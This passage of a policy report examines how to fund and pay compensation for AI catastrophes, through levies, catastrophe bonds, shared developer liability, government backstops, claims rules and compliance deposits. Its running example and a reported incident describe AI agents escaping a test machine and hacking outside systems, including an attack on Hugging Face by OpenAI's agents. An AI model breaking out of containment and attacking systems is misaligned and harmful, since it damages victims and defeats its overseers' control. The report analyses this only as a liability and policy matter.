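No accident has yet required the second layer. The largest payout so far was about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, well within the first layer. The Congressional Research Service compares the scheme's liability limit with the damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which have exceeded $90 billion for the public. The limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they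 might cause. Supporters reply that victims get a surer and perhaps faster payment than they would from ordinary lawsuits. The same trade-off would arise with AI, and victims would fare badly if developers got the limit without first promising a large sum.

### A levy on the companies that receive the cargo

Oil tankers have a different scheme, in which the shipping industry's customers pay for the largest spills. The shipowner pays first. Shipowners are strictly liable and must have insurance, but can normally limit their liability to an amount based on the ship's tonnage (IOPC Funds, 2025). If that amount doesn't cover the damage, victims can claim from the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which governments set up by treaty.

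The main fund, the 1992 Fund, can bring total compensation for one spill to 203 million special drawing rights, a unit defined by the International Monetary Fund. In countries that have joined the Supplementary Fund, the total can reach 750 million, according to the treaty texts published by IOPC Funds (2025). Both limits include what the shipowner pays. At the December 2025 exchange rate, they are about £208 million and £767 million.

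The money for oil spill compensation comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. Member governments decide how much the fund needs, and each company pays in proportion to the oil it received. IOPC Funds (2025) list two levies, totalling £45 million, for the *Marine Honour* spill in Singapore in June 2024. A company that received 10 million tonnes in 2023 would owe about £304,000. Because the levy depends on the oil received in the year before the spill, a company cannot avoid it by receiving less oil afterwards. If a levy is too high, the fund returns the surplus. Contributors paid £118 million after the *Erika* spill of 1999 and later got £51.2 million back.

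The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds have paid out £823 million since 1978, and companies pay 98% of the contributions they owe, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The main administrative problem is getting accurate information about oil shipments. At the end of 2025, 30 of the 1992 Fund's 123 member states had failed to submit at least one annual report. The fund can now bill companies based on estimates when reports are missing. If a state is two years behind on its reports, the fund also delays paying that government's claims after a spill, but still pays private victims without that delay.

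An AI version could charge large business customers for their use of AI models. If American businesses spent $200 billion a year on models (an invented figure), a 1% levy would raise $2 billion. The levy would spread the cost over far more companies than a charge on five developers. The 1992 Fund had more than 420 contributors, according to IOPC Funds (2023). A levy on American customers would also raise money from the use of foreign developers' models.

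A bank buying access to a model has no control over how the developer runs its hacking tests, so a flat levy would do little for safety. A legislature could set a lower rate for developers with better safety assessments, so that their models would be cheaper to use.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also pay investors to take on part of the risk. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modelled on those insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes.

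A developer sets up a separate company to issue a catastrophe bond. Investors buy the bond, and the company keeps their money in safe assets. Each year, the developer pays the investors interest, called a coupon. If no disaster meets the bond's conditions before the bond ends, the investors get their money back. If one does, some or all of that money goes towards compensation instead. Because the money is set aside in advance, compensation does not depend on whether the developer survives, as it would with a promise to pay after an accident.

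A bond's trigger, the condition for a payout, is hard to draft. A court judgment against the developer would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money faster, but the payout might not match the victims' losses. A bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total, which would avoid arguments over who was responsible but give each developer less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. For example, a technical failure could put the money in escrow until a court confirmed liability.

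Reti and Weil estimate that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a further 8% to 12%, four to six times the expected loss, because the risk is so uncertain. The coupon would therefore be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

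Even $500 million is less than 1% of the $60 billion loss. At the same prices, bonds for the $33 billion that the developer and its insurers could not pay would cost $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion a year. These bonds are therefore better suited to providing a middle layer above ordinary insurance than to covering a catastrophe.

The bonds' effect on safety might matter more than the amount they raise. Reti and Weil want each developer's coupon to depend on an independent index of its safety practices. A developer with $500 million of bonds would save $10 million a year if its coupon fell from 14% to 12%. An index that investors trusted could also help to set contributions to a larger fund. However, its compilers would need access to information about each developer's tests and incidents. Without it, the index would mostly measure how well companies write about safety.

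### Making other developers pay

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, addresses the missing $33 billion. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. He modelled it on state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay claims against a failed insurer.

In the example, the calculation is:

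$60 billion loss − $25 billion from the liable developer − $2 billion from insurance = $33 billion

Suppose the other four developers have annual revenues of $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion. If they divide the $33 billion in proportion to revenue, they pay 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of it, and the freight company recovers its full $2 million. The next table compares these payments with those under two other ways of dividing the bill, and shows what changes if Developer B cannot pay. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

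| Developer | Revenue | Computing power | Assessed risk | Revenue, if B cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.2 | 8.25 | 6.6 | 18.9 |
| B | 9.9 | 8.25 | 6.6 | 0 |
| C | 6.6 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| D | 3.3 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 4.7 |

Revenue is easy to measure and a reasonable guide to who can pay, but a developer with few customers may still have a dangerous model in testing. In the second column, the developers' shares of computing power are 25%, 25%, 40% and 10%. Developer C pays twice what it would under the revenue rule because it trains very large models but sells relatively little. Computing power is a better guide to a model's abilities than revenue, but it doesn't show whether the test machines are disconnected.

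If contributions are based on assessed risk, the shares are 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. Developer D has poor safeguards, so its bill triples to $9.9 billion, almost a year's revenue. This rule gives the best incentives but can charge a company far more than it can pay. Friedman would approximate risk with a formula that includes computing power, model size and revenue, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, uses financial measures to set banks' contributions. The FDIC collects money before banks fail. Developer D could pay a similar annual charge more easily than $9.9 billion after a disaster, and could reduce the charge by improving its safeguards.

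If Developer B fails, the other three developers could cover its $9.9 billion share in proportion to their revenue, as the last column shows. Developer A would then owe about $5.7 billion more, which might put it in financial trouble too. If the law instead limited each developer to its original share, the fund would be $9.9 billion short and the freight company would receive about $1.67 million.

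Reti and Weil expect that a disaster large enough to trigger an AI bond would probably also make AI companies' share prices fall sharply. All the developers would then find it harder to raise money just when they had to pay into the fund. Spreading the payments over several years would help only if victims could wait or somebody else could advance the money.

### A government backstop

A government can borrow quickly after a disaster, so in the example it could pay the victims the missing $33 billion at once and collect it from the other four developers over ten years. Developer A would then owe $1.32 billion a year plus interest instead of $13.2 billion immediately. Taxpayers would lose money only if a developer failed before it had finished paying.

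Governments sometimes accept much more of the risk. The US Department of Energy covers the full nuclear liability of the contractors that run its facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident. In return, the department can fine contractors for safety violations, and contractors' employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break nuclear safety rules can face criminal penalties. It would be hard to justify a government backstop for AI developers' liability without similar conditions.

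The Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have already called for a US government backstop for AI. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) compares AI with nuclear power and vaccines, where states have helped finance compensation. Tran questions whether public money should cover private technological risk in fields that, unlike vaccination, do not clearly produce a public good.

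A free government guarantee would also be a hidden subsidy to developers. If the annual chance of a disaster is 1%, a promise to pay $33 billion is worth about $330 million a year, before any allowance for uncertainty. The government should charge developers a fee based on risk and recover what it can from the industry after a disaster.

### Whether pooling makes developers careless

People may take greater risks if others will pay for the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. This problem would be serious if the fund paid before the liable developer had spent its own money. Suppose the developer paid only the first $10 billion itself, and the fund covered whatever remained after insurance. At a 1% annual chance of disaster, the developer's expected cost would fall from $250 million to $100 million a year.

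Friedman's main answer is to have the fund pay only after the liable developer has paid all it can. That developer's expected bill then stays at $250 million, the same as without a fund. In his view, victims now bear the cost of a judgment-proof developer's carelessness, and his scheme would shift that cost to the other developers.

He also considers exceptions, because a failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. The pool could then lend the developer money and require repayment over time. This exception would be easy to abuse, since almost any leading developer could claim that its survival was important for safety. An independent authority should decide whether to grant it, and the shareholders should still lose most of their investment.

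The other developers would have a new reason to watch the risky one. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, Developer A's $13.2 billion share is an expected cost of $132 million a year, so Developer A could sensibly spend a good deal on prevention. Friedman suggests that developers might share safety tools, agree on outside audits or form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. A mutual insurer could refuse to cover a developer that would not let inspectors check its test machines.

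The developers might not monitor each other well. Developer D's expected cost is only $33 million, so it may leave the monitoring to A. Developers also hide their most valuable research from each other. The mutual should therefore employ its own inspectors, who could report a safety failure without passing on trade secrets.

Risk-based contributions would give developers an incentive to improve, but a weaker one if the fund collects them only after a disaster. A developer that reduced its share from 30% to 20% would save $3.3 billion in a disaster caused by a competitor. If the annual chance of such a disaster is 1%, the expected saving is only $33 million a year. An annual charge would give the developer a more immediate reason to improve.

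### Competition and developers outside the scheme

A shared fund might also protect the largest developers from competition. An established company might survive a bill for several billion dollars, while a start-up might find no investors willing to accept the risk. The oil funds avoid part of this problem by charging only companies above a size threshold. A similar threshold for AI would have to consider risk as well as revenue, or a small company with a dangerous model could avoid contributing. Any mutual insurer should have to accept every developer that meets its published safety standards, so that its members could not use it to exclude rivals.

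Developers could use cooperation on safety as a cover for collusion. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful under American competition law, but he would allow an express exemption to remove doubt. The exemption should cover only safety testing, audits and insurance, and the developers should have to publish their agreements. If they agreed to delay a new model, a competition authority could then check whether the delay had a safety reason or merely kept prices high.

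Developers might also help each other avoid liability. In the example, the other four developers owe $33 billion only if the first is found liable, so they might pay for its defence or keep quiet about evidence of its carelessness. The duties to keep and disclose logs would therefore be particularly important. A scheme could also reduce the contribution of a developer that reported another's breach before an accident. Friedman accepts that his scheme depends on effective liability law, since developers have little reason to fear sharing damages that courts rarely award.

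Foreign developers are harder to include. The oil funds face a similar problem with the "dark fleet", which includes uninsured and unsafe ships. After the *Gulfstream* spill in Trinidad and Tobago in February 2024, the funds published advice on investigating ships whose registration or insurance is unclear. The 1992 Fund collected £10 million from contributors for that spill. An AI fund could likewise pay people harmed by a foreign developer and then try to recover the money. A country could require foreign developers to join the fund before they sold access to its customers, but this would not cover a developer that sold nothing there.

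A levy on sales would raise nothing from open-weight models that people download for free. The ARCH Act would make the original developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of releasing a model. The developer could buy insurance or pay into a fund for those five years, though this might deter small companies and universities from releasing models. A levy on large purchases of computing power would raise some money from people who run open models, but it would fall on legitimate users such as hospitals as well as on criminals.

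The fund's rules must also specify whether it pays when nobody can identify the responsible developer. Shared residual liability would not help these victims, because it applies only after a court has held a developer liable. A fund financed by annual levies could pay if an investigator had established that an AI system caused the loss. Law-abiding developers could fairly object to paying for harm caused by another developer's agent, but without the fund the freight company would bear the whole loss.

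## Deciding claims and paying victims

A fund with billions of dollars still has to decide whether the freight company qualifies, what it must prove and how much of its $2 million loss to pay. At present, few victims of AI appear to receive anything. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) found compensation in 65 of 1,060 recorded incidents, or about 6%. The companies behind the AI systems paid in 53 of those cases. Those responsible made public statements in 541 incidents.

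The incidents came from the AIAAIC repository, a public, volunteer-run collection of reports on AI harms. The researchers studied 200 incidents closely to list ten kinds of response, such as lawsuits, product recalls and compensation. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to look for each kind across the whole collection. On a sample of 200 that they checked against human judgments, it identified responses correctly 87% of the time.

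The 6% is the share of recorded incidents in which the model found compensation, not the share of valid claims that get paid. Some incidents caused no loss that anyone could price, some lawsuits were still running, and news reports often miss private settlements. Because compensation was rare, even a low error rate would distort the count. If the model wrongly found compensation in just 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 65 would be mistakes. Even so, most of the recorded incidents led to no known payment.

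### Three programmes that pay victims

Since 1988, the US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid people injured by common vaccines, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, must appear within four hours of certain vaccines. If an injury meets the table's conditions, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, the claimant must prove causation. The program covers medical costs and lost wages, according to HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that runs it. It also pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death.

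By August 2026, the programme had compensated 13,310 of the 26,670 petitions decided, about half, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). Of the decided petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, 74% succeeded. The government conceded 36% of those successful claims and settled 59%, so only 5% needed a contested ruling.

Even so, a decision takes two to three years on average, although the statutory target is 240 days. The programme also pays lawyers' reasonable fees, often even when their clients lose. In the 2025 fiscal year, legal fees and costs made up about $64 million of the $207 million paid out, or 31%. A no-fault scheme can still be expensive if people argue about causation.

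Injuries are harder to prove in a second American programme, which handles claims over emergency products such as COVID-19 vaccines. It generally gives people one year to file and requires "compelling" scientific evidence unless an injury table applies. It pays no lawyers' fees and allows no appeal to a court. By June 2026, it had found 149 claimants eligible in 8,004 decisions, about 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The two programmes' success rates aren't directly comparable, because they receive different claims and many applicants to the second may have had weak ones. But a fund that offers little help with evidence is likely to reject many people.

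Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund less than two weeks after the 2001 attacks, partly to protect airlines from ruinous lawsuits. Anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue the airlines, but could still sue people who had knowingly taken part in the attacks. An official called the special master estimated the earnings each family had lost, added fixed sums for suffering, and subtracted life insurance and pensions. Families could ask him for a hearing but could not appeal to a court.

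By June 2004, the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund had paid or authorised 2,425 death claims and had about 400 left, Insurance Journal reported. The average death award was just above $2 million and the median was $1.7 million. The fund had also rejected 1,651 of 4,429 injury claims. Most bereaved families therefore had an answer within three years of the attacks. The families of high earners received more, and the special master, Kenneth Feinberg, later said that any future fund should pay every family the same amount.

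Congress reopened the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund in 2011 for people who had become ill after exposure to the attack sites. By the end of 2025, the fund had awarded more than $16.8 billion to over 71,000 claimants since reopening. New claims are still increasing, from an average of 700 a month in 2024 to 900, according to the fund's *VCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its special master reports that people find it harder to prove they were at an eligible location as documents disappear and memories fade.

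In the third precedent, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued an AI developer over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 before costs for each of 482,460 listed works. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the works by April. Participation in class actions averages below 10%, according to estimates cited in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

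These claims were comparatively simple to decide because a book was either on the list or not, and nobody had to prove lost sales. The lawyers requested $187.5 million in fees, and the judge awarded $101.6 million, about 7% of the fund. About $1.38 billion remains, before interest, after that fee, other expenses and a reserve for future costs. That would provide roughly $3,130 for each work claimed by April, or $2,860 if rightsholders claimed every work. Anthropic gets none of the unclaimed money back. According to Silicon Canals, it is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, about three years after the authors sued.

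| | Vaccine programme | September 11 fund | Bartz settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What claimants must show | A listed injury within the time limit, or causation | Death or injury from the attacks or later exposure | Rights in a listed book |
| Amount | Individual, with a cap on pain and suffering | Individual | The same for each work |
| Right to sue | Claimant chooses after the decision | Claimant gives it up on filing | Members give up claims over past copying unless they opt out |
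| Appeal | To the courts | No court appeal | No appeal from the special master on disputes between rightsholders |
| Speed | Two to three years on average | Most death claims within three years of the attacks | Last payment due about three years after the suit |
| Source of money | Tax on vaccine doses | Taxpayers | Anthropic |

### Rules for an AI fund

An AI fund could use a table like the vaccine programme's. The fund might presume causation if a developer's records show that an agent entered a system and the owner's logs show corrupted data there within the next 48 hours. The freight company could then claim without paying for an expert investigation. The fund could rebut the presumption with evidence that another intruder had already corrupted the data. The table would need regular updates, because agents may learn to cause damage that appears weeks later.

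The fund should cover the cost of repairing systems and restoring data, as well as personal injury. Lost business is harder to assess. The freight company could prove cancelled bookings from its accounts, but a competitor might claim that it also lost customers because it had to suspend a shared service. A sensible rule would cover lost profits only for the owner of a damaged system, perhaps for up to 90 days, and leave more distant losses to the courts.

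Fixed payments suit losses that are small, similar and difficult to prove. If the agent copied 100,000 customers' addresses, paying each customer $100 would cost $10 million and require little more than a list of names. But a fixed $50,000 for every hacked company would cover only 2.5% of the freight company's $2 million loss and overpay a company with a $5,000 repair bill. The fund should therefore assess larger losses individually. It should also deduct other compensation. If the freight company's cyber insurer has paid $500,000, the fund should consider only the remaining $1.5 million.

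Deadlines also need care, because victims may not know that an AI agent harmed them. PolicyRisk (2026) gives the vaccine programme's limit as three years from the first symptoms, or two from a death. An AI fund would be fairer if the three years started when the victim learned, or reasonably should have learned, of the agent's involvement. The fund could add a final cut-off of ten years from the incident and a narrow exception for hardship. In *Bartz*, the judge accepted a late request to leave the settlement from a Spanish-speaking author in Mexico who had suffered a stroke, but refused one from a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer who had received a notice.

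Appeals slow a scheme but help correct inconsistent decisions. One reviewer could decide claims below $100,000, and larger claims could have a single appeal to a panel of three. The fund should publish its reasons without naming the victims, so two companies with the same damage can check whether they received similar treatment.

Victims should not have to give up a lawsuit before they know what they will receive. The vaccine programme is fairer in this respect, because people can reject an award and sue, although federal law restricts suits against manufacturers. The freight company should have perhaps 60 days after seeing its award to decide whether to accept it. If it accepts, it should give up its claim only for the losses the fund has paid for, and only up to the amount paid. The release in *Bartz* is a useful model because it was narrow, and authors kept their claims over the models'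 outputs and Anthropic's future conduct.

### A proposal for people injured by AI

Under one academic proposal, a European fund would compensate only people who suffer physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm, and some relatives of people who die. It would cover systems that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as AI in certain safety components. Victims would not have to prove that the system was defective. Providers would contribute to the fund, or their distributors would if the provider was outside the EU.

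The proposal suggests a list of compensable injuries, modelled on the September 11 fund's list of presumed conditions. One official would decide simple claims and a panel of three complex ones, as in a Dutch fund for victims of violent crime. The fund might also be able to recover its payments from those legally responsible.

The freight company would get nothing from the fund, because property damage and financial losses would stay under ordinary liability law. This limit is meant to keep property disputes from delaying payments to injured people, but it would exclude most of the known harm from the 2026 break-ins. The proposal also leaves open whether parents or other relatives could claim, and whether the fund should cover lost data. According to the proposal, researchers still need to study whether the fund is feasible, whether it would encourage innovation and whether it would weaken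 the incentive to prevent harm.

### When claims exceed the money

Suppose a fund has $2 billion and receives $5 billion of valid claims. If it reduces every claim by the same percentage, each victim gets 40% of their claim. The freight company receives $800,000 of its $2 million, and a person with $100,000 of medical bills receives $40,000.

Now suppose $1 billion of the claims are for injuries and the fund pays those first, in full. The injured person receives the whole $100,000. The fund's remaining $1 billion must cover $4 billion of other claims, so the freight company gets 25%, or $500,000. This seems fairer if companies can absorb losses more easily than people can pay for treatment. But the lower payment might force a small business to close, and paying injuries first gives claimants a reason to describe financial losses as psychological injuries. The fund should require medical evidence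 and announce the order of payment before any disaster.

A US fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism shows how much the rule for dividing money can matter. The fund first paid every claimant the same percentage, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks* by the consultancy Edgeworth Economics. Congress later divided the money between September 11 claimants and everyone else, and the September 11 claimants received much smaller percentages. Edgeworth estimates that they would have received $1.5 billion more under the old rule.

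Late claims are another problem. If the $2 billion fund pays 40% immediately and another $1 billion of claims then arrives, it has nothing left to pay them. If it had waited, it could have paid everyone 33%. It could instead pay claimants 25% at once and the rest of their share after the deadline. In 2019, the September 11 fund announced that it had "insufficient money" for current and projected claims, as CBS News' *9/11 Victims Compensation Fund is running out of money* reported. It cut payments, with larger cuts for later claimants, until Congress provided permanent funding and it made up the difference. An AI fund financed only by developers could not count on a similar rescue.

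### Computing power instead of cash

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power, rather than money, to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. He also asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full records so that researchers could study the attack, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, notes that neither demand was a lawsuit.

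Jacobs (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by late July 2026. OpenAI later gave outside investigators some of the transcripts, which is much less than publishing everything. Hugging Face had indicated that it would not sue, so it had no obvious way to make OpenAI provide the rest.

Compensation in kind can help people whom a cash award would miss. Better defences might protect the next company an agent attacks, and public records could help researchers understand why the agents behaved as they did. But the freight company needs cash to pay its repair bill. The stated value of services can also exceed what they cost the developer. If OpenAI had spare capacity and could provide computing power priced at $100 million for only $40 million (an invented figure), the commitment would cost it much less than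 a $100 million payment. A fund should therefore allow services only in addition to cash or with the victim's consent, and should count them at their cost to the developer when judging whether they deter a breach.

People also disagree about who should benefit. Delangue treated the attack as a problem for the whole field, but Jacobs reports that some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test. If they are right, a large industry-wide response would be harder to justify. Since full records may contain working attack methods, a fund might give them to approved researchers first.

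### Recovering the money from the developer

Easy payment creates a serious problem if the fund never recovers the money, because victims stop suing and the developer that broke its promise pays little more than its competitors. The vaccine programme works somewhat like this, since its tax is $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, however many injuries a particular manufacturer's product causes. New Zealand goes further, with a public scheme that pays for accidental injuries and generally bars people from suing for compensatory damages. In *Bartz*, by contrast, Anthropic pays the $1.5 billion itself, so the same money compensates authors and penalises the company.

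In the earlier example, a developer could save $2 million by breaking a commitment, which would cost outsiders an expected $5 million. Suppose a fund pays every victim and charges the losses to the whole industry, with this developer contributing 20%. The developer would expect to pay $1 million, so it would still gain $1 million by breaking the commitment.

If the fund recovers its payments from the developer 60% of the time, the developer expects to repay $3 million. It also bears 20% of the other $2 million, so its total is $3.4 million and compliance is cheaper than violation. A recovery rate of 60% may be optimistic, but a permanent fund with its own investigators should succeed more often than thousands of separate victims. Unlike Hugging Face, the fund would also have no customers or business partners to protect.

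Insurers commonly recover money through subrogation, which means taking over the claim of the person they have paid. Subrogation alone may not be enough here, because the fund would inherit every weakness in the freight company's case. If a court would refuse the company damages for a purely financial loss, it would refuse the fund too. The statute or contract that creates the fund should therefore give it a direct claim:

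> After paying a victim, the fund may recover the payment and its reasonable costs from Developer Inc. if a breach of a duty in Annex A caused the loss. The fund will pay the victim without waiting for its claim against Developer Inc. to end. Developer Inc. may dispute the breach, the causal link and the amount, but the victim keeps the payment whatever the result.

The fund pays the freight company after a simple check, but the developer gets a full hearing before it has to repay anything. An ordinary lawsuit would decide both disputes together. Without the hearing, the fund might approve doubtful claims because it expected the developer to cover them.

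Contributions pay for running the fund and for losses it can't recover. Developers may object that they would pay twice, first through contributions and again when the fund recovers money from them, but the fund could use recoveries to reduce everyone's next bill. A careful developer would then benefit when the fund pursued a careless one. If the fund had paid the freight company only 40% of its loss, the company should receive the missing $1.2 million from any recovery before contributors get a discount. The fund's claim must therefore cover the whole loss, not just the amount it has paid.

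## Making payments depend on compliance

A fund can recover money from a developer only after somebody has suffered a loss, but a payment that depends on compliance can cost the developer money earlier. Suppose an inspector finds the test machine online and unplugs it before any agent gets out. The freight company has lost nothing and has no claim, but the developer could still lose a deposit.

### Six ways to attach money to a promise

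| Device | Who pays whom | When | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Developer pays a trustee, who returns the money or forfeits it | Before the risky activity | Ethereum's validators |
| Performance bond | A guarantor pays for the repair work, then bills the developer | After the developer fails to do the work | American coal mines |
| Rebate | A fund returns part of the developer's contribution | After a year without a breach | Ohio's workers' compensation insurer |
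| Withheld pay | The company keeps its executives' deferred pay | After a breach | Wells Fargo |
| Payment for pausing | A government or an industry pays the developer | During the pause | American farmland left uncultivated |
| Liability protection | Victims give up some claims, so the developer pays them less | After an accident, if the developer had a certificate | Ohio's data security law |

A deposit works best when a breach can be proved without an investigation, as on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Validators, the people whose computers confirm Ethereum's transactions, must each deposit at least 32 units of its currency. If a validator signs two contradictory records, the signatures prove the breach, and the software takes part of the deposit and expels the validator. Few AI safety commitments are so easy to check, although a commitment to keep a test machine disconnected would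 come close if a tamper-proof log recorded any traffic leaving the machine.

A performance bond guarantees that somebody will do a job. A 1977 federal law requires American coal companies to provide a bond before they start a surface mine. The bond must be large enough for the regulator to restore the land if the company doesn't. Some states accepted large companies' own promises instead of money or an outside guarantee. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, Wyoming held only the company's promise for $411 million, and at first secured a priority claim to just $61 million. An AI developer's bond should therefore come from a bank or insurer. It could pay for finding an agent's copies and warning the owners of affected systems, but a bond sized to cover that work might be far too small to deter a profitable breach.

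Rebates are usually modest. For example, Ohio's state workers' compensation insurer refunds a few percent of premiums to employers that run approved drug-free safety programmes. Individuals can lose much more when their pay is withheld or reclaimed. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf. The bank kept that money, so customers did not benefit from it directly.

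The US government pays farmers an annual rent to leave environmentally sensitive land uncultivated for 10 to 15 years, and a farmer who breaks the contract must generally repay the rent with interest. A government could pay developers in the same way to postpone training a dangerous model. Checking that a developer has complied would be harder than checking a field, where an inspector can see a crop from the road.

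### How large the payment must be

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model months early without its promised safeguards. Call this gain G. Let p be the probability that somebody discovers the breach, D the deposit that the developer would then lose, and L the damages it would then pay. The expected cost of a breach is p(D + L), so a developer that cares only about money keeps its promise if:

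p(D + L) ≥ G

In an invented example where p is 0.25 and L is $400 million, D + L must be at least $2 billion, so the deposit must be at least $1.6 billion. With no deposit and the $1 million maximum penalty under SB 53, the expected cost of the breach would be about $100 million, nearly all of it damages, and the developer could expect a net gain of almost $400 million. The state would have to prove 1,600 separate violations for the penalties to equal the deposit.

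The calculation changes if inspectors make mistakes. Let q be the probability that a developer which kept its promise is penalised anyway. Compliance then has an expected cost of q(D + L), and only the difference between the two costs deters a breach:

(p − q)(D + L) ≥ G

If q is 0.05, D + L must be at least $2.5 billion and the deposit rises to $2.1 billion. Assuming one finding a year, an honest developer would expect to lose $125 million a year to wrong findings. As q approaches p, the necessary deposit grows without limit, because a developer gains nothing by complying if the inspector can't tell compliance from violation.

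A deposit is expensive even if the developer always gets it back. Suppose the developer's investors expect a 12% return and the trustee's safe assets earn 4%. Tying up $2.1 billion then costs $168 million a year. According to an estimate in AI Frontiers, investors would charge 10% to 14% a year to fund catastrophe bonds. At those rates, the deposit would cost $210 million to $294 million a year. This is only a rough guide, because the rates include compensation for the risk of losing the money. If outside investors bore that loss, the forfeiture would hardly deter the developer, so they must be able to recover the money from the developer after a breach.

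Better detection is a cheaper way to deter violations than a larger deposit. If more inspections raised p from 0.25 to 0.5, the deposit could fall from $2.1 billion to about $711 million, and its annual cost from $168 million to $57 million. The $111 million saved each year would cover the computing costs of more than 250 investigations like the one after the Hugging Face attack.

The same formula applies to the smaller devices. If p is 0.25 and a developer contributes $200 million a year to a fund, the threat of losing a 10% rebate after a breach adds only $5 million to the expected cost of breaking the promise. That might persuade the developer to sign its inspection records but not to give up $500 million. Putting executives' pay at risk can have more effect per dollar, because the people who decide may receive only a small part of the company's gain. To deter an executive who would earn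 a $5 million bonus for an early release, at least $20 million of deferred pay must be at risk. If the release would also increase the value of the executive's shares by $10 million, the amount rises to $60 million.

Private parties may not be able to enforce such large forfeitures. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract clause that sets a payment out of proportion to the loss the parties could have expected, because they regard it as a penalty. They may do so even if the contract calls the payment something else. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), California's Supreme Court struck down a charge for early repayment of a loan because the lender waived it for borrowers who had paid on time. A developer that forfeited a $2.1 billion deposit when nobody had been hurt could easily make the same argument. A statute requiring the deposit would be safer. AI Frontiers suggests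 that regulators could make catastrophe bonds a licensing condition, and a legislature could do the same with deposits.

### Liability protection as a reward

Few developers would volunteer to pay a deposit this large. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes instead to reward developers for joining by protecting them from some lawsuits. A government commission would license several private certifiers. A developer could choose one, meet its safety standards and undergo an annual audit. In exchange, victims could not bring tort claims (claims for wrongful injury, such as negligence) against the developer over other people's misuse of its models.

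The freight company would keep its claim over the internal hacking test because Ball expressly excludes harm from a developer's own use of a model, including a model that escapes from a secure environment. But if a criminal had used the developer's public model to corrupt the booking system, the company would lose its claim unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Switching off a promised filter to save money might well qualify, but forgetting to update it probably wouldn't.

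Ball argues that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, whose providers are not usually liable for their customers' crimes. In his view, almost any misuse of human-level intelligence is foreseeable, so ordinary negligence law could make developers liable for much of what people do with it. He also worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the first standards, one unusual case at a time. These concerns are reasonable, but the comparison with a telephone company is weaker for a developer that has promised to filter dangerous requests, since it can control some kinds of misuse.

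He also cites estimates that victims receive about half the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% in the US vaccine programme. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims' share in that programme was only about 69%. More importantly, the programme restricts injured people's right to sue but gives them a fund to claim from. Ball's proposal would restrict their right to sue certified developers without providing another source of compensation.

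The protection can weaken deterrence. If a certified developer no longer has to pay damages, L in the earlier formula falls to zero and the necessary deposit rises from $1.6 billion to $2 billion. Certification makes up for this only if the audits prevent enough breaches, or if a developer loses the protection for harm its breach causes. Ball offers weaker versions of the protection, such as full protection only below $500 million of property damage, with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care above that amount.

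California legislators disagreed about this bargain when they considered SB 813. The nonprofit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, which made certification a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence also covered businesses that used a certified product. The committee gave the example of a company that put self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious safety problems. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer.

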